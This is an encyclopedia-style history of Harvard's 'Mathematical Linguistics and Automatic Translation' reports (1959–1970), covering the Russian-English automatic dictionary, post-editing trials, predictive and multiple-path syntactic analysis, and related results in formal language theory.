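# The Harvard reports on "Mathematical Linguistics and Automatic Translation"

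## What the reports were and who wrote them

The Harvard reports on "Mathematical Linguistics and Automatic Translation" are a numbered series of technical reports from the Computation Laboratory of Harvard University. The laboratory issued the first, NSF-1, in January 1959 and NSF-24 in 1970. Anthony Oettinger led the project. "NSF" stands for its sponsor, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. The US Air Force provided part of the money through its Rome Air Development Center. The early reports deal with translating Russian scientific prose into English by computer, and the late ones mostly with English grammar.

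### Background

The idea of machine translation goes back to the mathematician Warren Weaver. According to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), Weaver suggested to the British computer scientist A. D. Booth in 1946 that all languages might share basic elements that wartime code-breaking methods could detect. Booth made the more modest claim that any digital computer with enough storage could make a dictionary translation. In July 1949 Weaver wrote a memorandum called "Translation", and groups at the University of Washington, the University of California at Los Angeles and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took up the problem. In *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation*, Oettinger (1963) recalled a "handful of investigators" in those first years: Booth in London, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Victor Yngve at MIT,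 and himself at Harvard.

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM ran the first program to translate Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of only 250 words and six rules of syntax, which Leon Dostert of Georgetown had formulated. The press covered the experiment widely. Soviet scientists began their own research in 1955 and credited the Georgetown work as their starting point.

The American interest stemmed from the volume of Russian scientific writing. A witness from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the House committee that the Soviet Union published about 780 million words of scientific and technical literature a year, and that the United States translated about 53 million of them. The witness also said that a human translator could produce no more than 2,600 words a day. At that rate, translating the rest would have kept some 1,100 translators busy all year, though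 nobody proposed to translate all of it. Oettinger was less convinced of the need. He called the idea that nations could not cope with the flow of technical information a "belief", and thought the phrase "information explosion" somewhat exaggerated.

Harvard's work on automatic translation began well before the numbered reports. *Current Research on Automatic Translation at Harvard University and Predictive Syntactic Analysis* (Oettinger and Sherry, 1960) dates it to 1950, intermittently at first and with a growing group from 1956. In 1954 the Air Force paid for experiments in which Oettinger used a magnetic drum and electronic circuits to look up the meanings of Russian words. His chapter on the design of a Russian-English technical dictionary, listed in the Machine Translation Archive's *Index to applications of MT*, came out in 1955. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation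 Research* dates the first NSF grant to Harvard for translation research to 31 January 1958, and NSF-1 followed a year later.

### The research plan

For the House hearings of 1960, the NSF summarised each grantee's aims. Harvard's plan was based on the judgement that the processes of translation were "not well enough defined to justify construction of any complete translation system". The laboratory would therefore first find efficient ways to compile and maintain an automatic dictionary, a program that replaces each word of a text with its possible equivalents in another language without analysing the sentence. The dictionary would give readers a rough word-by-word version and researchers an experimental tool for the studies that high-quality translation still required. The laboratory would also continue research towards "faithful, smooth translation".

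Other groups chose differently. Georgetown proposed to extend its 1954 experiment directly, adding the rules needed to translate complete texts in organic chemistry. The CIA, which supported Georgetown, wanted a usable product early and better results later. MIT's group was closer to Harvard in outlook and spent most of its effort on grammar and theory. The NSF told the committee that it gave its grantees no instructions, so the decision to start with a dictionary was presumably Harvard's own. The summary was written when the dictionary was already running, and hindsight may have made the order of steps look more deliberate than it was. But Oettinger and Sherry described the dictionary's purpose in much the same way, calling it both a component of a future translator and an "interim approximation" to one.

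### Basic terms

Russian marks much of its grammar by changing the ends of words. In *gaza*, a form of the word for "gas", the *stem* is *gaz* and the *affix* is *-a*. A Russian noun has about a dozen such forms, and an adjective or a verb has many more. A dictionary that stores stems and recognises affixes can therefore be much smaller than one with a separate entry for every form. Harvard's dictionary covered about 15,000 words in more than 150,000 forms.

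A *correspondent* is an English word listed in the dictionary as a possible equivalent of a Russian word. Most Russian words have several. Edward Cannon of the National Bureau of Standards illustrated the difficulty of choosing among possible equivalents to the House committee with the English word "bore". A Russian translator who saw it without context could not tell whether it meant part of a gun or a tiresome person, or was the past tense of "bear".

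*Syntax* is the way words combine into sentences. Plath (1961), in *Automatic Sentence Diagramming*, gave a pair of Russian sentences that show why a dictionary cannot do without it:

- *Krasnyy stol imeet nogi* ("The red table has legs")
- *Krasnye nogi imeet stol* ("The table has red legs")

Both sentences have the order adjective, noun, verb, noun, but the subject comes before the verb in the first and after it in the second. A word-by-word translation of the second is "red legs has table". The form *stol* alone does not show whether the table is the subject, because it can be either nominative (the case of the subject) or accusative (the case of the direct object). But the verb *imeet* is singular, so its subject must be the one table and not the several legs.

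A *phrase-structure grammar* is a set of rules that break a sentence into phrases and phrases into words. Kuno (1963), in *Syntactic Structure and Ambiguity of English*, used six rules to produce the sentence "The summer came.":

- S → SP VP PD (a sentence is a subject phrase, a predicate and a full stop)
- SP → T SP′ (a subject phrase is an article position followed by the rest of the phrase)
- T → article
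- SP′ → noun
- VP → intransitive verb
- PD → full stop

Starting from S and replacing each symbol in turn gives article, noun, verb, full stop, and the record of replacements forms a tree with S at the top. An analysis program has the harder task of recovering the tree from the words. The Harvard grammars were context-free, meaning that a rule applies whatever the surrounding words are. For example, VP may become an intransitive verb no matter what subject comes before it. Oettinger accepted that context-free grammars cannot handle some rare constructions, such as strings in which a series of items A, B, C, D must recur later in the same order, but he did not think this was a reason to reject these grammars for English or Russian.

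### The list of reports

No single source lists the whole series. The entries below come mainly from the reference lists of papers by laboratory members and from later linguistics bibliographies. The contents of NSF-7, NSF-13 to NSF-15, NSF-18, NSF-19 and NSF-21 to NSF-23 remain unidentified.

| Report | Date | Author and title, or known contents |
|---|---|---|
| NSF-1 | January 1959 | Giuliano, "An Experimental Study of Automatic Language Translation" (Harvard thesis) |
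| NSF-2 | March 1959 | Individual titles unidentified; cited for the methods of the dictionary |
| NSF-3 | August 1959 | Individual titles unidentified; cited for the methods of the dictionary |
| NSF-4 | 1960 | Papers including Bossert, "The Implementation of Predictive Analysis", and Bossert, Giuliano and Grant, "Automatic Syntactic Analysis of English" |
| NSF-5 | 1960? | Possibly Sherry, "Syntactic Analysis in Automatic Translation" (Harvard thesis); number unconfirmed |
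| NSF-6 | 1961 | Includes Foust and Walkling, "A Preliminary Structural Transfer System" |
| NSF-8 | 1963 | Kuno, "The Current Grammar for the Multiple-path English Analyzer"; Kuno and Oettinger, "Multiple-path Syntactic Analyzer" (updated version) |
| NSF-9 | 1963 | Kuno, "The Multiple-path Syntactic Analyzer for English" and a study of its output |
| NSF-10 | 1963 | Evey, "The Theory and Application of Pushdown Store Machines" (thesis) |
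| NSF-11 | 1963 | Greibach, "Inverses of Phrase Structure Generators" (thesis) |
| NSF-12 | 1963 | Plath, "Multiple-path Syntactic Analyzer of Russian" |
| NSF-16 | 1965 | Lakoff, "On the Nature of Syntactic Irregularity" (Indiana University thesis) |
| NSF-17 | 1966 | Papers by Lakoff, Ross and Peters |
| NSF-20 | 1968 | Papers by Lakoff, Ross and Carden |
| NSF-24 | 1970 | Papers by Lakoff and Fraser, among others |

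It is uncertain whether Sherry's 1960 thesis was NSF-5, because Plath cited it without a report number. The date would fit, since NSF-4 is from 1960 and NSF-6 is from 1961. Most of the later entries are based on the bibliography in *Theoretical Study Effort of High Quality Translation*. It lists a paper by Lakoff and Peters in "NSF-27", which is a misprint, since the same paper appears under Lakoff's name as part of NSF-17.

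The reports varied in form. At least four were doctoral theses issued as reports. Others, such as NSF-4 and NSF-17, were collections of papers, each with its own section number. NSF-8 and NSF-9 documented a working program, with the grammar in one volume and a description of the analyser and its output in the other. Some of the work also appeared elsewhere. At a conference in Teddington, England, in September 1961, Foust and Walkling gave a paper with the same title as theirs in NSF-6. A 1969 anthology reprinted the paper by Lakoff and Peters.

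### The authors

Oettinger was the principal investigator and had proposed an automatic dictionary in the early 1950s. He was professor of linguistics and applied mathematics by October 1964, when The Harvard Crimson's *Carroll and Oettinger Named to Work* (1964) reported his appointment to a National Academy of Sciences committee on mechanical translation.

Vincent Giuliano and William Foust helped compile the dictionary, and Foust later worked on the automatic inflection of English words. Murray Sherry ran the experiments in predictive analysis, a method of reading a sentence from left to right while keeping a list of the grammatical elements still expected. The method came from Ida Rhodes of the National Bureau of Standards, who collaborated with the Harvard group but did not belong to it. Sherry had moved to the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories by the time he published *The Identification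 of Nested Structures in Predictive Syntactic Analysis* (1961).

Susumu Kuno, with Oettinger, developed the multiple-path analyser for English, a program that finds every structure its grammar allows for a sentence. Warren Plath wrote a program that drew sentence diagrams, then built the Russian counterpart of Kuno's analyser. Two of the 1963 theses were theoretical. J. Evey studied machines with a pushdown store, a memory in which the last item put in is the first taken out, and Sheila Greibach worked out how grammars that generate sentences relate to programs that analyse them.

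Linguists wrote the later reports. Several had doctorates from elsewhere, George Lakoff from Indiana University and John Robert Ross and Bruce Fraser from MIT. Yet the library record of Lakoff's thesis, *On the nature of syntactic irregularity* (1965), describes it as a report to the NSF with Oettinger as principal investigator, just like the studies of Russian.

### From translation to linguistic theory

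In 1961 the reports were still about translation. Foust and Walkling (1961), in *A Preliminary Structural Transfer System*, set out rules for turning the structure of an analysed Russian sentence into an English one by inserting, deleting, changing and rearranging its parts. For example, the analysis labels the Russian word *kholodno* as a neuter singular adjective serving as the predicate. One rule supplies the missing verb "be" in the present tense, another supplies a neuter singular pronoun as subject, and the result is "it is cold". Foust and Walkling called the rules provisional and counted their own intuition among the sources. They expected the standard word order the rules imposed to give correct and readable English, "if monotonous and stylistically inelegant".

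By 1963 the titles concern analysers, grammars and abstract machines, and several of the reports are about English, the intended target language for the laboratory's translations. This shift had begun by 1960, when NSF-4 included a paper on the automatic analysis of English. The group still worked on Russian, as Plath's NSF-12 shows. Analysing English may also have served translation, because Oettinger argued that nobody had managed to describe the differences between two languages without first describing each of them.

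The second change came between 1963 and 1965. The new reports belonged to the school of Noam Chomsky, whose transformational grammar supplements phrase-structure rules with rules that convert one sentence structure into another. The laboratory was already interested in this theory. Kuno described a working phrase-structure analyser as an "essential prerequisite" for using transformations to analyse sentences. But the research that appeared from 1965 was of a different kind, as a paper from NSF-17 illustrates.

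In *A Note on Negation*, Lakoff (1966) argued against deriving English "neither ... nor" sentences from two negative sentences joined by "and", even though the two forms are logically equivalent. By one of De Morgan's laws, "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B", so a grammar might derive "John neither likes Harry nor admires Bill" from "John doesn't like Harry and John doesn't admire Bill". But "John neither likes eggs nor doesn't like eggs" is also acceptable English, if contradictory, and the same derivation would need a source containing "John doesn't not like eggs", with two negatives in one clause. Lakoff held that no such source exists. The argument depends on a native speaker's judgement of invented English sentences and requires no computer or knowledge of Russian.

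The other known titles from 1966 are similar and include "Stative adjectives and verbs in English" and "A proposed rule of tree-pruning". Such work continued after the 1966 report of ALPAC, the committee that reviewed government support for machine translation. NSF-20 (1968) included a 45-page study by Guy Carden called "English Quantifiers", which is in the bibliography of *The origin and development of generative semantics*. The series still had "Automatic Translation" in its title when NSF-24 appeared in 1970. That report ran to more than 300 pages, and in it Lakoff wrote about presupposition and the role of deduction in grammar.

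## Building and testing the Russian-English dictionary

The automatic dictionary began as a design in Oettinger's doctoral thesis. Oettinger (1954) estimated that a magnetic drum could hold nearly 5,000 Russian words with their most frequent English equivalents, and proposed connecting it to a Russian typewriter for input and an English one for output. The dictionary the laboratory eventually built was larger and ran on a Univac I, a general-purpose computer that kept its data on magnetic tape. Its vocabulary was mainly scientific, with many terms from mathematics and electronics.

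### Compiling the entries

*Linguistic and Machine Methods for Compiling and Updating the Harvard Automatic Dictionary* (Oettinger, Foust and colleagues, 1958) describes two ways the laboratory considered for choosing words, and compares them to panning for gold and fishing with a net. The first was to go through texts and list every new form. This finds only words in current use, but the common ones keep recurring, so the yield of new forms soon falls. The second was to take words in bulk from existing dictionaries, which is quick but brings in some that nobody needs. The laboratory started with the second method, taking nearly 10,000 words from a general dictionary and an electronics dictionary, and planned to add others as they turned up in texts.

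Ordinary dictionaries list one form of each word, but a text may contain any of its forms, and a Russian verb has well over 100, counting participles. The laboratory therefore generated all the forms first and then reduced them to stems. A clerk assigned each word to one of 38 inflection classes for nouns, 8 for adjectives or 46 for verbs, and the computer produced the forms by rule. A second procedure, *inverse inflection*, split every form into a stem and an ending, and the computer kept one copy of each different stem. For example, *komnata* ("room"), *komnatu* and *komnatami* all have the stem *komnat-*, so one entry covers all three.

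The computer later applied the same cutting rules to the words of a text. The cuts had to be the same both times, but they did not have to match those in a grammar book. Some classes combined words with slightly different endings, so the computer also generated a few forms that do not exist in Russian. These did little harm, because they usually led to a stem that was already on the list.

Some words needed more than one stem, such as *kishka* ("gut"), which gains a vowel in the genitive plural, *kishok*. Only 24 of the first 7,600 words classified were too irregular to fit any of the classes. A person with little Russian could classify about 1,000 words a day, but adding the English correspondents took more knowledge. The compilers wrote these in by hand and ranked them by likely frequency of use, though Oettinger and colleagues admitted that the order was at first "somewhat arbitrary".

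The Harvard researchers expected that a separate entry for every form would increase the file size and search time about tenfold. The actual saving from storing stems was smaller, with about one entry for every five forms in both 1959 and 1960. In *Research on automatic translation at the Harvard Computation Laboratory*, Giuliano and Oettinger (1959) reported 22,000 stem entries for about 10,000 words and 100,000 forms. By February 1960 the dictionary had 30,000 entries for 15,000 words and 150,000 forms, according to Oettinger and Sherry. They declared this phase of the research complete and offered the file and its programs to other investigators. Oettinger's book *Automatic Language Translation* (1960) gives the full account.

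### Processing a text

A typist first copied the Russian text, up to about 3,000 words, onto magnetic tape. The keyboard had Cyrillic letters in lower case and Roman letters in upper case. The typist needed to know the Cyrillic alphabet but not Russian. Equations and illustrations were described in English comments, which the typist put between dollar signs.

Oettinger (1958), in *An Input Device for the Harvard Automatic Dictionary*, explained that the computer sorted words by comparing the codes of their letters, so the codes had to follow the order of the Russian alphabet. Simply relabeling the keys of a standard machine would have given й the code for Q. The laboratory therefore had special parts made that let the typewriter record the right codes directly. The printer was unchanged and would have printed *den'* ("day") as "56EU", so another program had to convert the codes into a readable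 Roman spelling.

The computer then ran a series of routines, each of which read one tape and wrote another:

1. *Standardise* put every word, punctuation mark and comment into an item of fixed length and gave it a serial number.
2. *Split* cut each Russian word into stem and ending.
3. *Alphabetise* sorted the items by stem, and by ending where the stems were the same.
4. *Search* ran the sorted text and the dictionary forward together. At each match it copied out the whole dictionary entry, along with the word's ending and serial number.
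5. *Restore text order* sorted the entries by serial number.
6. The last routines converted the Russian into Roman letters and laid out the result for printing.

For example, the second routine cut *prityazheniem*, a form of the word for "attraction", into *prityazheni-* and *-em*. The search found an entry coded as a neuter, inanimate noun that normally occurs only in the singular. The fifth routine returned this entry to the word's original place in the sentence. Its output, called the *augmented text*, was the Russian text with a full dictionary entry attached to each word. The laboratory kept it as input for sentence analysis.

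The two sorting steps were necessary because the dictionary did not fit in the computer's memory and had to be kept on six reels of tape. The Univac's memory held 1,000 machine words and each entry occupied 30, so there was room for at most 33 entries. Oettinger (1959) described a simpler dictionary program for a general audience in *Automatic (Transference, Translation, Remittance, Shunting)*. It compares a typed word with each stored Russian word in turn and prints the English word stored beside the match, which works if the whole dictionary is in memory.

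Reading a reel took about four minutes, so one pass through all six took about 24 minutes, however long the text was. Without sorting, the computer would have had to wind the tape to a new position for every word, which Giuliano and Oettinger thought might take several minutes each time. At three minutes a word, a 1,000-word text would have taken 50 hours. With sorting, the complete run for a text of that length took about an hour. They estimated that a faster computer with a larger memory could do the same work 10 to 100 times as fast.

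### Homographs and missing words

The printout gave the English correspondents of each Russian word in a column. Two different words sometimes had the same stem. *Gran* ("grain") and *gran'* ("border") both become *gran-*, and in 1959 the computer printed both entries and marked the second as a homograph. If a word was not in the dictionary, the computer printed the Russian in Roman letters with a warning mark and added it to an alphabetical list on which a reader could write the English. A typing error could also cause a word to be treated as missing. In the discussion of Giuliano and Oettinger's paper, D. G. Owen suggested that when the computer could not find a word, it should look for similar spellings, allowing for one wrong, missing or extra letter or for two letters in the wrong order.

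A program can resolve many homographs by checking their endings. The ending *-om* in *granom* fits "grain" but not "border", so the program can reject the second entry. *Automatic Affix Interpretation and Reliability of the Harvard Automatic Dictionary* (Sherry, 1960) described the finished version, which worked out the possible cases and numbers of nouns and adjectives, and the person, tense and mood of verbs. Words like *stol* ("table"), whose nominative and accusative are identical, remained ambiguous.

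In January 1960 Sherry tested the system on all the texts in the laboratory's tape library, which contained 104,097 words in 14,698 distinct forms. After the program had rejected the entries that did not fit, 358 forms (2.4%) still led to more than one entry. These were common words and made up 4.8% of the running text. Genuinely ambiguous forms, which Sherry called essential homographs, accounted for 84% of these occurrences, and errors in the dictionary or the programs accounted for about 9%.

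Another 150 forms (1.0% of forms, 0.3% of the text) led only to entries that the program rejected. The main causes were missing words and typing errors. Mistakes in the dictionary itself affected fewer than one word in a thousand. Sherry concluded that the system was more accurate and reliable than any other known system of comparable size, but gave no figures for the others.

These results show that the stems and endings worked well together. They are less informative about vocabulary, because Sherry's list of problems left out any word that led to no dictionary entry. The test also did not check whether the English correspondents suited the text.

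### English endings

The dictionary listed English words in a standard form, so a Russian verb meaning "does" came out as "to do". In *Automatic English Inflection*, Foust (1960) described a program to supply the right form. It used six classes of nouns and eight of verbs, and assigned most words to a class by their last letters. A noun ending in "-h" takes "-s" ("paths"), unless it ends in "-ch" or "-sh", when it takes "-es" ("benches"). The program first checked a list of exceptions, such as "stomach", which takes "-s" even though it ends in "-ch".

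The spelling of an English verb did not always show how to inflect it. The final "r" doubles in "inferred" but not in "suffered" because the stress differs, and English spelling does not mark stress, so a person had to classify such verbs by hand. For correspondents of several words, such as "intensity of magnetization", a marker showed which word to inflect.

Foust assumed that number and tense are always the same in Russian and English and called the system "only a first approximation". The assumption sometimes fails. For example, the Russian word for "money", *den'gi*, is plural.

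### The post-editing trial

The laboratory also tested the dictionary with readers. By 1959 it had processed more than two dozen texts of 1,000 to 3,000 words for volunteers, mostly graduate students in the sciences, who chose texts from their own fields. The volunteers turned the word-by-word output into readable English by hand, a process called *post-editing*. A post-editor drew arrows from one chosen English correspondent to the next and wrote in any missing words, and a typist copied out the result. In one post-edited passage, a comparison of measurements "leads even to the supposition that the speed of light changes with time".

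How useful the output was depended on the reader, in Giuliano and Oettinger's preliminary view:

| Reader | Result |
|---|---|
| Has a technical background and a little Russian | Understood and translated texts much faster |
| Has a technical background but no Russian | Produced passable translations more slowly, usually with a few sentences incomplete |
| Knows literary Russian and English but not the subject | Gained little, and a specialist still had to check for technical errors |
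| Senior scientist, expert in both languages | Had no need of the output and was more likely to find it a hindrance |
| Lacks technical training or writes English poorly | Could not produce a good translation with or without it |

The most frequent complaint was that 5 to 10% of the words in a text were missing from the dictionary, so the reader would have had to look them up in an ordinary one. Volunteers also disliked the layout, which put so little text on a page that they were constantly turning pages.

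Giuliano and Oettinger acknowledged that they had not yet evaluated the translations systematically. All the volunteers finished within hours, and Giuliano and Oettinger suggested that the work "might" otherwise have taken days, but they gave no timings for people working without the machine. The volunteers were also unusually motivated, because they had picked articles they wanted to read. The trial is reasonable evidence that a scientist could get through a Russian article with this kind of help, but it does not show how much time the help saved.

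### Finding translation rules

Post-editors manually made the changes that a complete translation program would have to make automatically. Giuliano planned two programs to help discover rules for these changes.

The first, the *trial translator*, would apply rules written by linguists to large amounts of text. A rule had the form "if condition P holds, make change Q", as in this example from Giuliano and Oettinger:

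~PREP(k−1) · N(k) · GP(k) → INS(of the, k)

Here "~" means "not" and "·" means "and". If word *k* is a noun in the genitive plural and the word before it is not a preposition, the program inserts "of the" before the noun's translation. They called this rule too simple to be valid. Linguists would read the output, revise the rules and run the program again. At the time, few if any of the published rules for translating Russian had been tested on a large body of text.

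The second program, the *formula finder*, would derive the rules itself by comparing augmented texts with their post-edited translations. A linguist would still have to specify the change to study and the conditions that might govern it. Giuliano (1960), in *The Logic of Automatic Formula Synthesis*, gave the example of inserting "of" before a genitive noun that depends on another noun. Three conditions might matter: whether the phrase is in a subordinate clause, whether an adjective modifies the genitive noun, and whether the other noun is the object of a preposition.

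Three yes-or-no conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations. For each one, the program would count how often it occurs in the Russian (X) and how often the post-editor made the change (Y), and then calculate Z = Y/X. The following counts are Giuliano's, invented to illustrate the method:

| Subordinate clause | Adjective | Preposition | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
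| no | yes | no | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 118 | 118 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 61 | 61 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The rule consists of the rows where Z = 1. The third and fourth rows differ only in the preposition, so the program can merge them. The resulting rule inserts "of" in a main clause if there is an adjective, and in a subordinate clause if there is a preposition but no adjective.

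Real post-editors would not be so consistent. If Z was between 0 and 1, the program would treat it as 0, so that a rule never made a change that the post-editor had sometimes avoided. In another invented example, the editor inserts "of" in 107 cases out of 194, and the resulting rule never inserts it. Even if the editor slipped only once, inserting it in 117 cases out of 118, the rule would never insert it. The program would also enter 0 for any combination that did not occur in the texts. A realistic problem would have many of these, because each added condition doubles the number of possible combinations, and 20 conditions give more than a million.

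Giuliano (1961), in *A Formula Finder for the Automatic Synthesis of Translation Algorithms*, tried to reduce the inconsistency by restricting the post-editors. He told them to keep the Russian word order wherever the result was clear, so they were to write "the oscillations of the voltage of the trigger" even though "trigger voltage" is smoother. Rules derived from such translations would presumably have produced the same stiff English. Giuliano also warned that a rule was certain to work only on the texts it was derived from.

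When Giuliano submitted this paper in August 1959, the laboratory had about 40,000 words of post-edited text but had not yet written the programs for the formula finder. Six months later, Giuliano told a symposium that nobody yet knew whether a machine could derive translation rules from parallel texts. The greatest practical obstacle was manual post-editing. Research on Russian syntax was also going well enough that Giuliano doubted whether it needed "such a relatively exotic tool". Neither paper includes a rule derived from a real text.

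### Uses and costs

Oettinger's main practical argument for the dictionary was that, even without post-editing, a specialist could use the rough output to sort foreign articles into those that were already clear enough, those that were irrelevant, and those that were important but too obscure. Professional translators would then translate only the last group. He made this argument in 1955 and repeated it in 1963, regretting only the word "translated" and adding that experiments had shown that technically competent readers could use such material effectively.

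This use requires the machine to print all the reasonable correspondents. The title of Oettinger's 1959 essay, for example, is a crude dictionary version of *Avtomaticheskiy perevod*, "automatic translation", in which *perevod* has four correspondents. A reader who knows the subject can pick out "translation" from the list, but could hardly guess it from "automatic shunting" alone.

Oettinger criticised a widely publicised American system, built around a photographic memory, for listing a single English correspondent for most Russian words. This made the output look much neater, but tests by a major potential user showed that readers were helpless whenever that one word was wrong. They had to find the original and consult someone who knew Russian, which took more time and money than doing without the machine.

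The cost of typing was a more serious problem because it affected every translation program. In 1959 Giuliano and Oettinger considered the cost of their Russian typewriter reasonable. Four years later Oettinger wrote that transcribing a text cost considerably more per word than processing it by computer. As a result, even the crudest machine output usually still cost more than ordinary human translation, without counting the cost of research. Oettinger gave no figures and noted that very few groups had kept records. Machines that could read print were not yet a solution, since for the foreseeable future they would handle only very uniform material such as typewritten pages.

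High typing costs particularly weaken the case for using the dictionary to sort articles, because a typist would have to copy each article in full before a specialist could reject it as irrelevant. Oettinger concluded that the value of automatic dictionaries was "still rather doubtful" where cost mattered most, and that the short-term answer to the language barrier was to train more bilingual technical specialists.

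## Working out sentence structure by prediction

The dictionary gave the possible meanings of each Russian word and the cases, numbers or tenses its ending allowed, but it did not show how the words of a sentence fitted together. In September 1959 the laboratory began working on this problem with predictive analysis, the method Ida Rhodes had devised at the National Bureau of Standards.

### Rhodes's method

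The beginning of a sentence limits what can follow, and the method relies on this. Rhodes's *A New Approach to the Mechanical Translation of Russian* (February 1959) set out a program that began every sentence with two expectations, a subject and a predicate. Both had an urgency number of 2, meaning that the sentence must contain them. The program would take the words in order and compare each word's possible grammatical roles with the list of expectations. The first expectation that fitted would determine the word's role for the time being. The program would then delete that expectation and add any new ones the word created.

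Rhodes's example was a sentence by the mathematician Chebyshev, *Teoriya veroyatnostey sluzhit oporoyu vsem znaniyam* ("The theory of probability serves as a support to all knowledge"). The first word is a feminine noun in the nominative singular, so it fulfils the expectation of a subject. It also creates two expectations with an urgency of 0, which the program deletes if the next word does not fulfil them. One is for a noun in the genitive, to be translated with "of". The second word, a genitive plural, fulfils it. The result for the whole sentence was "(THE) [TEOR] (OF) PROBABILITY-S SERV-S (AS) AID (TO) ALL SCIENCE-S". The word in square brackets was missing from the sample dictionary, which had no stems of non-Slavic origin.

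At the end of the sentence, the program would check for three problems: a required expectation still on the list, an unresolved conflict, or too many words that had matched no expectation. Rhodes arbitrarily set the limit for unmatched words at 10% of the sentence. If the program found any of these problems, it would read the sentence again using information from the earlier readings, up to ten times in all.

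Rhodes probably worked out the example by hand, because only the dictionary look-up was running at the time. The National Bureau of Standards' *A New Approach to the Mechanical Syntactic Analysis of Russian* shows that the group was still programming the sentence analysis in November 1959. The group had sorted the difficulties of translation into ten kinds and could cope "more or less successfully" with five, which depended mainly on syntax. It put off problems of meaning, such as whether "calculus" refers to a kidney stone or mathematics.

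### The Harvard version

In February 1960 Oettinger and Sherry described a simplified form of the method, which used these concepts:

- *Alternative functions* are the grammatical roles that a word could have according to the dictionary, such as nominative or accusative for *stol* ("table").
- The *prediction pool* is the list of elements still expected. It works as a pushdown store, so the program tests the newest prediction first.
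- A *span indicator* shows how long a prediction stays in the pool. The next word must fulfil a prediction marked 00, or the program drops it. Some word in the sentence must fulfil a prediction marked 01. A prediction marked 02 can be fulfilled more than once, so the program never erases it.
- *Hindsight* is a record of information that may be useful later, including functions that the program considered but did not select.
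- The *chain number* counts the words that fulfilled no prediction.

For each word, the program went through the pool in order and compared every prediction with all the word's alternative functions. It selected the first function that fulfilled a prediction and stored any other matches in hindsight. If the pool contained a prediction of a subject above one of an object, for example, the program would select the nominative for *stol* and store the accusative in hindsight. If nothing matched, it arbitrarily selected the word's first function and raised the chain number by one.

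Oettinger and Sherry believed they had "necessary and probably sufficient conditions" for a correct analysis. The chain number had to be zero, and no prediction marked 01 could remain in the pool at the end. They valued the method partly because it could detect its own errors this way and still analyse phrases and clauses that came after an error.

Their confidence drew on a theory of artificial languages. In the notation of the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an operator comes before the items it connects, so y + (y + y) becomes + y + y y. A program can check such a formula by starting with a single prediction of a formula. Each plus sign fulfils one prediction and adds two, and each y fulfils one and adds none. In this example, the number of outstanding predictions after each symbol is therefore 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The formula is well formed because the count first reaches zero at the last symbol.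 Oettinger and Sherry could prove that their programs for this notation succeeded if and only if the formula was well formed.

Every formula in this notation has only one structure, so a successful analysis must be the right one. A Russian or English sentence may have several, so an analysis can meet both of the 1960 conditions and still be wrong.

### Following every path

By 1963 Oettinger considered this a general weakness of automatic translation. Systems that analysed syntax at all had given each sentence "at best a single structure", with no guarantee that it was correct or, if correct, the most likely in context. Harvard's multiple-path analyser, first presented in Munich in 1962, was meant to address this weakness.

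As Kuno and Oettinger (1963), in *Syntactic Structure and Ambiguity of English*, explained, the analyser keeps a separate prediction pool for each possible structure. At each word it takes these steps:

1. It looks in the grammar for rules that match the top prediction in the pool and the class of the word, such as noun or article.
2. If there is no such rule, it abandons the pool.
3. Otherwise it removes the top prediction, makes one copy of the pool for each matching rule, and puts that rule's new predictions on top of the copy.
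4. It continues to the next word with each pool in turn.

A structure is acceptable if the pool is empty at the end of the sentence. If a word belongs to several classes, the program tries each of them.

A toy grammar for "They are flying planes" shows how this works. It uses words instead of word classes and leaves out the full stop:

- S → they V
- V → are N
- V → are G M
- N → flying M
- G → flying
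- M → planes

The program begins with S in the pool. The word "they" replaces S with V. Two rules match V and "are", so the program makes two copies of the pool:

| Word read | Path 1: rule used | Path 1: pool afterwards | Path 2: rule used | Path 2: pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they | S → they V | V | S → they V | V |
| are | V → are N | N | V → are G M | G M |
| flying | N → flying M | M | G → flying | M |
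| planes | M → planes | empty | M → planes | empty |

Both paths succeed. In path 1, "are" is the whole verb and "flying" describes the planes, so "they" refers to planes in flight. In path 2, the verb is "are flying", and "they" refers to the pilots. A program that followed only one path would have ended with an empty pool and no sign of the other reading.

The results depend entirely on the grammar. For instance, the toy grammar rejects "They are flying" because M is still in both pools at the end. Harvard's 1963 English grammar had 133 word classes, 82 kinds of prediction and about 2,100 rules, and was meant to cover most sentences in scientific papers.

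With a grammar of this size, most paths lead nowhere. Kuno and Oettinger gave the example of a 15-word sentence beginning "The increase in flow stress was attributed to vacancies". The program found one structure, the right one, in less than 0.1 minutes on an IBM 7090. Along the way it discarded:

- 550 paths because too few words remained to fulfil the predictions in the pool
- 155 paths because the pool contained too many predictions, which suggested more deeply nested clauses than people use
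- 14 paths because a verb did not agree with its subject, probably when the program tried "flow" or "stress" as a verb

The second test could in principle have removed a correct analysis, but the limit for this sentence was eight predictions, not counting optional ones, and no legitimate analysis had ever needed more than six.

In *A System for Transformational Analysis*, Kuno (1965) named only two automatic systems in operation with comparatively large English grammars: Harvard's and one by J. Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California.

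### What Evey and Greibach proved

The two theoretical theses of 1963 placed the analyser within a general theory. Evey's thesis, issued as NSF-10, was about *non-deterministic* pushdown store machines. Such a machine may have several possible moves at each step, and it accepts a string of symbols if at least one sequence of moves succeeds. The multiple-path analyser is a practical version of this idea, because it tries all the moves by copying the pool.

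Evey proved that the languages these machines can accept are exactly those that context-free grammars can generate. Oettinger (1965) reports in *Automatic Processing of Natural and Formal Languages* that Chomsky proved the same result independently.

Greibach's thesis, NSF-11, dealt with the form of the rules. The analyser needs rules of the form

P → c P₁ … Pₖ

where P is a prediction, c is the class of the next word and P₁ to Pₖ are the new predictions, if any. Many context-free grammars contain other kinds of rule. For example, these two generate the strings a, ab, abb and so on:

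- X → X b
- X → a

A program reading from left to right cannot use the first rule safely. It could replace X with X b, then replace the new X in the same way, and continue for ever without reading a symbol. But four rules of the required form generate the same strings:

- X → a
- X → a Z
- Z → b
- Z → b Z

Greibach proved that every context-free grammar has an equivalent in this standard form, and gave a procedure for finding it. The conversion can also preserve the number of structures each sentence has.

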